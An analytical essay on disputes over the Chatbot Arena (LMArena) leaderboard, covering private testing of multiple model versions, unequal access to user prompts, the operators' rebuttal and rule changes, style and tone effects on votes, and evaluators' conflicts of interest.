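Singh and colleagues say that testing ten versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, but elsewhere they say that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best score.

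Choosing the best of ten versions gives an expected gain of 100 points only if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established scores, chance produces a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, where n is the number of decided votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

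### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can discuss images, without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With margins that wide, two copies will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

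They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A gap of 38 points would be unusual if the versions were equally good, so the site's users probably preferred the higher-scoring one. A company that could test only one version might have released the lower-scoring one.

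### Who gets the data

Testing more models also gives a company more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% combined. At their peaks, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of a day's votes, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones.

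These prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
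|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a language model judging the answers. It didn't improve results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### The operators' reply

The operators disputed most of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

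| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private tests can add about 100 points | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in |
| Identical copies got different scores | Their margins of error overlap |
| Large companies get special treatment | Any company can test as many versions as the site has room for, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 |
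| The policy on private tests was unstated | The rules have been public since March 2024 |
| Open models get little of the data | Open models make up 40.9%, because the 8.8% figure leaves out models such as Llama |
| Training on the site's data improves results by up to 112% | The experiment used a language-model judge and no human votes |
| Some companies' models appear far more often | The site shows the best models more often so that users have a better experience |

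LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible if all the versions are equally good. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. New votes shrink the error, but only gradually if the old votes still count. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, about 7 of the 11 points would remain.

The reply doesn't settle what happens when the versions really differ. LMArena considers it good for the site to help a company find its best model, and users do benefit. But a company with 27 attempts has an advantage over an equally capable one with a single attempt. It also learns which version appeals to Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of its customers.

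The overlapping margins confirm that the two copies' results differed by chance. The criticism still stands, because a company that can publish the higher result benefits from that chance difference.

Both sides have a point about the policy. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but it promised in its reply to update them to "explicitly state" that every company could test several versions. A small laboratory reading the old rules might not have known that it could do this.

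The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about what counts as "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 29.7% of the data to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. The combined share of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%.

LMArena is right that the training experiment didn't measure human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But that correlation was measured on other models, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

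### What changed after the dispute

Another controversy had already forced a change in the rules. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked above GPT-4o on the site, but that version was not the one Meta had released to the public. The operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published the 2,000 votes mentioned above and added the public version to the site. A company that wants a score for a model just before its release must now confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one it will release.

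The operators also adopted some of the recommendations in "The Leaderboard Illusion". Since June 2025 they have kept a public list of retired models, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Since September 2025 they have marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the company first tested the model anonymously. They remove the label once enough people have voted on the released version, though the rule doesn't specify how many. This rule is stricter than their original plan, which applied only if a company tested more than ten versions at once.

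The most important recommendations were to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three. The April 2026 rules include neither. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they haven't released. They also receive conversations from these tests to help improve their models. Readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a score came from one attempt or 30.

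### Length, formatting and tone

People who vote on answers may be responding to their appearance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, tried to separate style from content. It added four style measures to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each pair of answers, it compared lengths like this:

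(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives only 0.02, because readers hardly notice a difference of 20 tokens between long answers.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest, for lists, was 0.031. If the measures were scaled by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between equally good models. Adjusting for all four measures moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are old, but the adjustment was still part of the site's default text ranking in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

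The adjustment may remove too much. A longer answer to a maths problem may be better because it explains the steps, and LMSYS acknowledges that its data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. An experiment could do so by showing voters long and short versions of the same answer.

An answer's tone may also affect votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but better models may also have written more cheerful answers, and this figure doesn't adjust for that. In the full calculation, tone had a much smaller coefficient than length, though adjusting for tone still lowered the rank of the customised Llama 4.

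The company Surge AI examined 500 votes, disagreed with 52% of them and called those wrong. Some probably were, since one of its examples is a vote for an answer containing a made-up fact about *The Wizard of Oz*. But Zhao and colleagues found that careful judges often disagree too, so a disputed vote isn't necessarily wrong. Surge AI also sells human evaluations, so it benefits if companies lose faith in free votes.

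### Evaluators with customers

A company could avoid careless voters and leaked prompts by hiring experts to judge answers to secret questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) warns that this creates other problems. Its main example is Scale AI, which sold training data to AI companies and also ranked their models. Such an evaluator has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its customers. Even if it is honest, the people who write the training data may also judge the answers, and they will tend to prefer those that resemble their own.

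Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both copies' answers to 805 new questions.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
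|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 61% |

The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 Elo points ahead of the copy trained on Claude's when GPT-4o was the judge, and 81 points behind when Claude was. Bansal and Maini conclude that each judge favours its own copy, but the results show only that at least one does, not which. If the copies were equally good, only Claude was biased, but if Claude's copy was better, GPT-4o may have been the biased one. Human experts might be more or less biased than language models.

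They recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests. They contrasted Chatbot Arena with Scale AI because Chatbot Arena didn't sell training data, but the recommendation has become more relevant to it since September 2025, when it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI companies, including the kind of company it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. Because most of the votes are private, readers can't easily rule out that customers get better ranks, though the sales don't mean that they do. Scale AI, which sells training data, has also launched a ranking based on users' preferences, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

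### Conversation or help with a task

Users mostly vote on help with a task. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena's introduction to the 140,000 conversations, reports that 25.8% of prompts involved coding and 11.7% creative writing. Users also have particular interests. Singh and colleagues mention that the early set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

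Only 17.8% of the conversations had more than one turn when the user first voted. In the rest, the user judged a single reply, so those votes miss the same things as ChatEval's.

About 30% of votes come later in a session, but these don't follow one chatbot through a conversation either, because after each vote the site picks two new models and gives them the winning answer as if it were their own earlier reply. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini's results fell less when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. So these votes partly measure how well a model continues a conversation that another model started. In 2026, the operators found a similar advantage in votes from single-model chats, and they now correct for it.

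Even for tasks, a user's vote reflects only what they could notice. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such rankings reward answers that seem helpful and do little to penalise factual errors or dishonesty. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that the rankings measure how persuasive typical users find an answer. That conclusion is too broad for coding, where users can run the program before voting. It is more convincing for medical or legal questions, which many users ask because they don't know the answer.

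The company has since added rankings that rely less on opinion. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks partly by what users do, such as whether they download the finished file or ask the model to try again.
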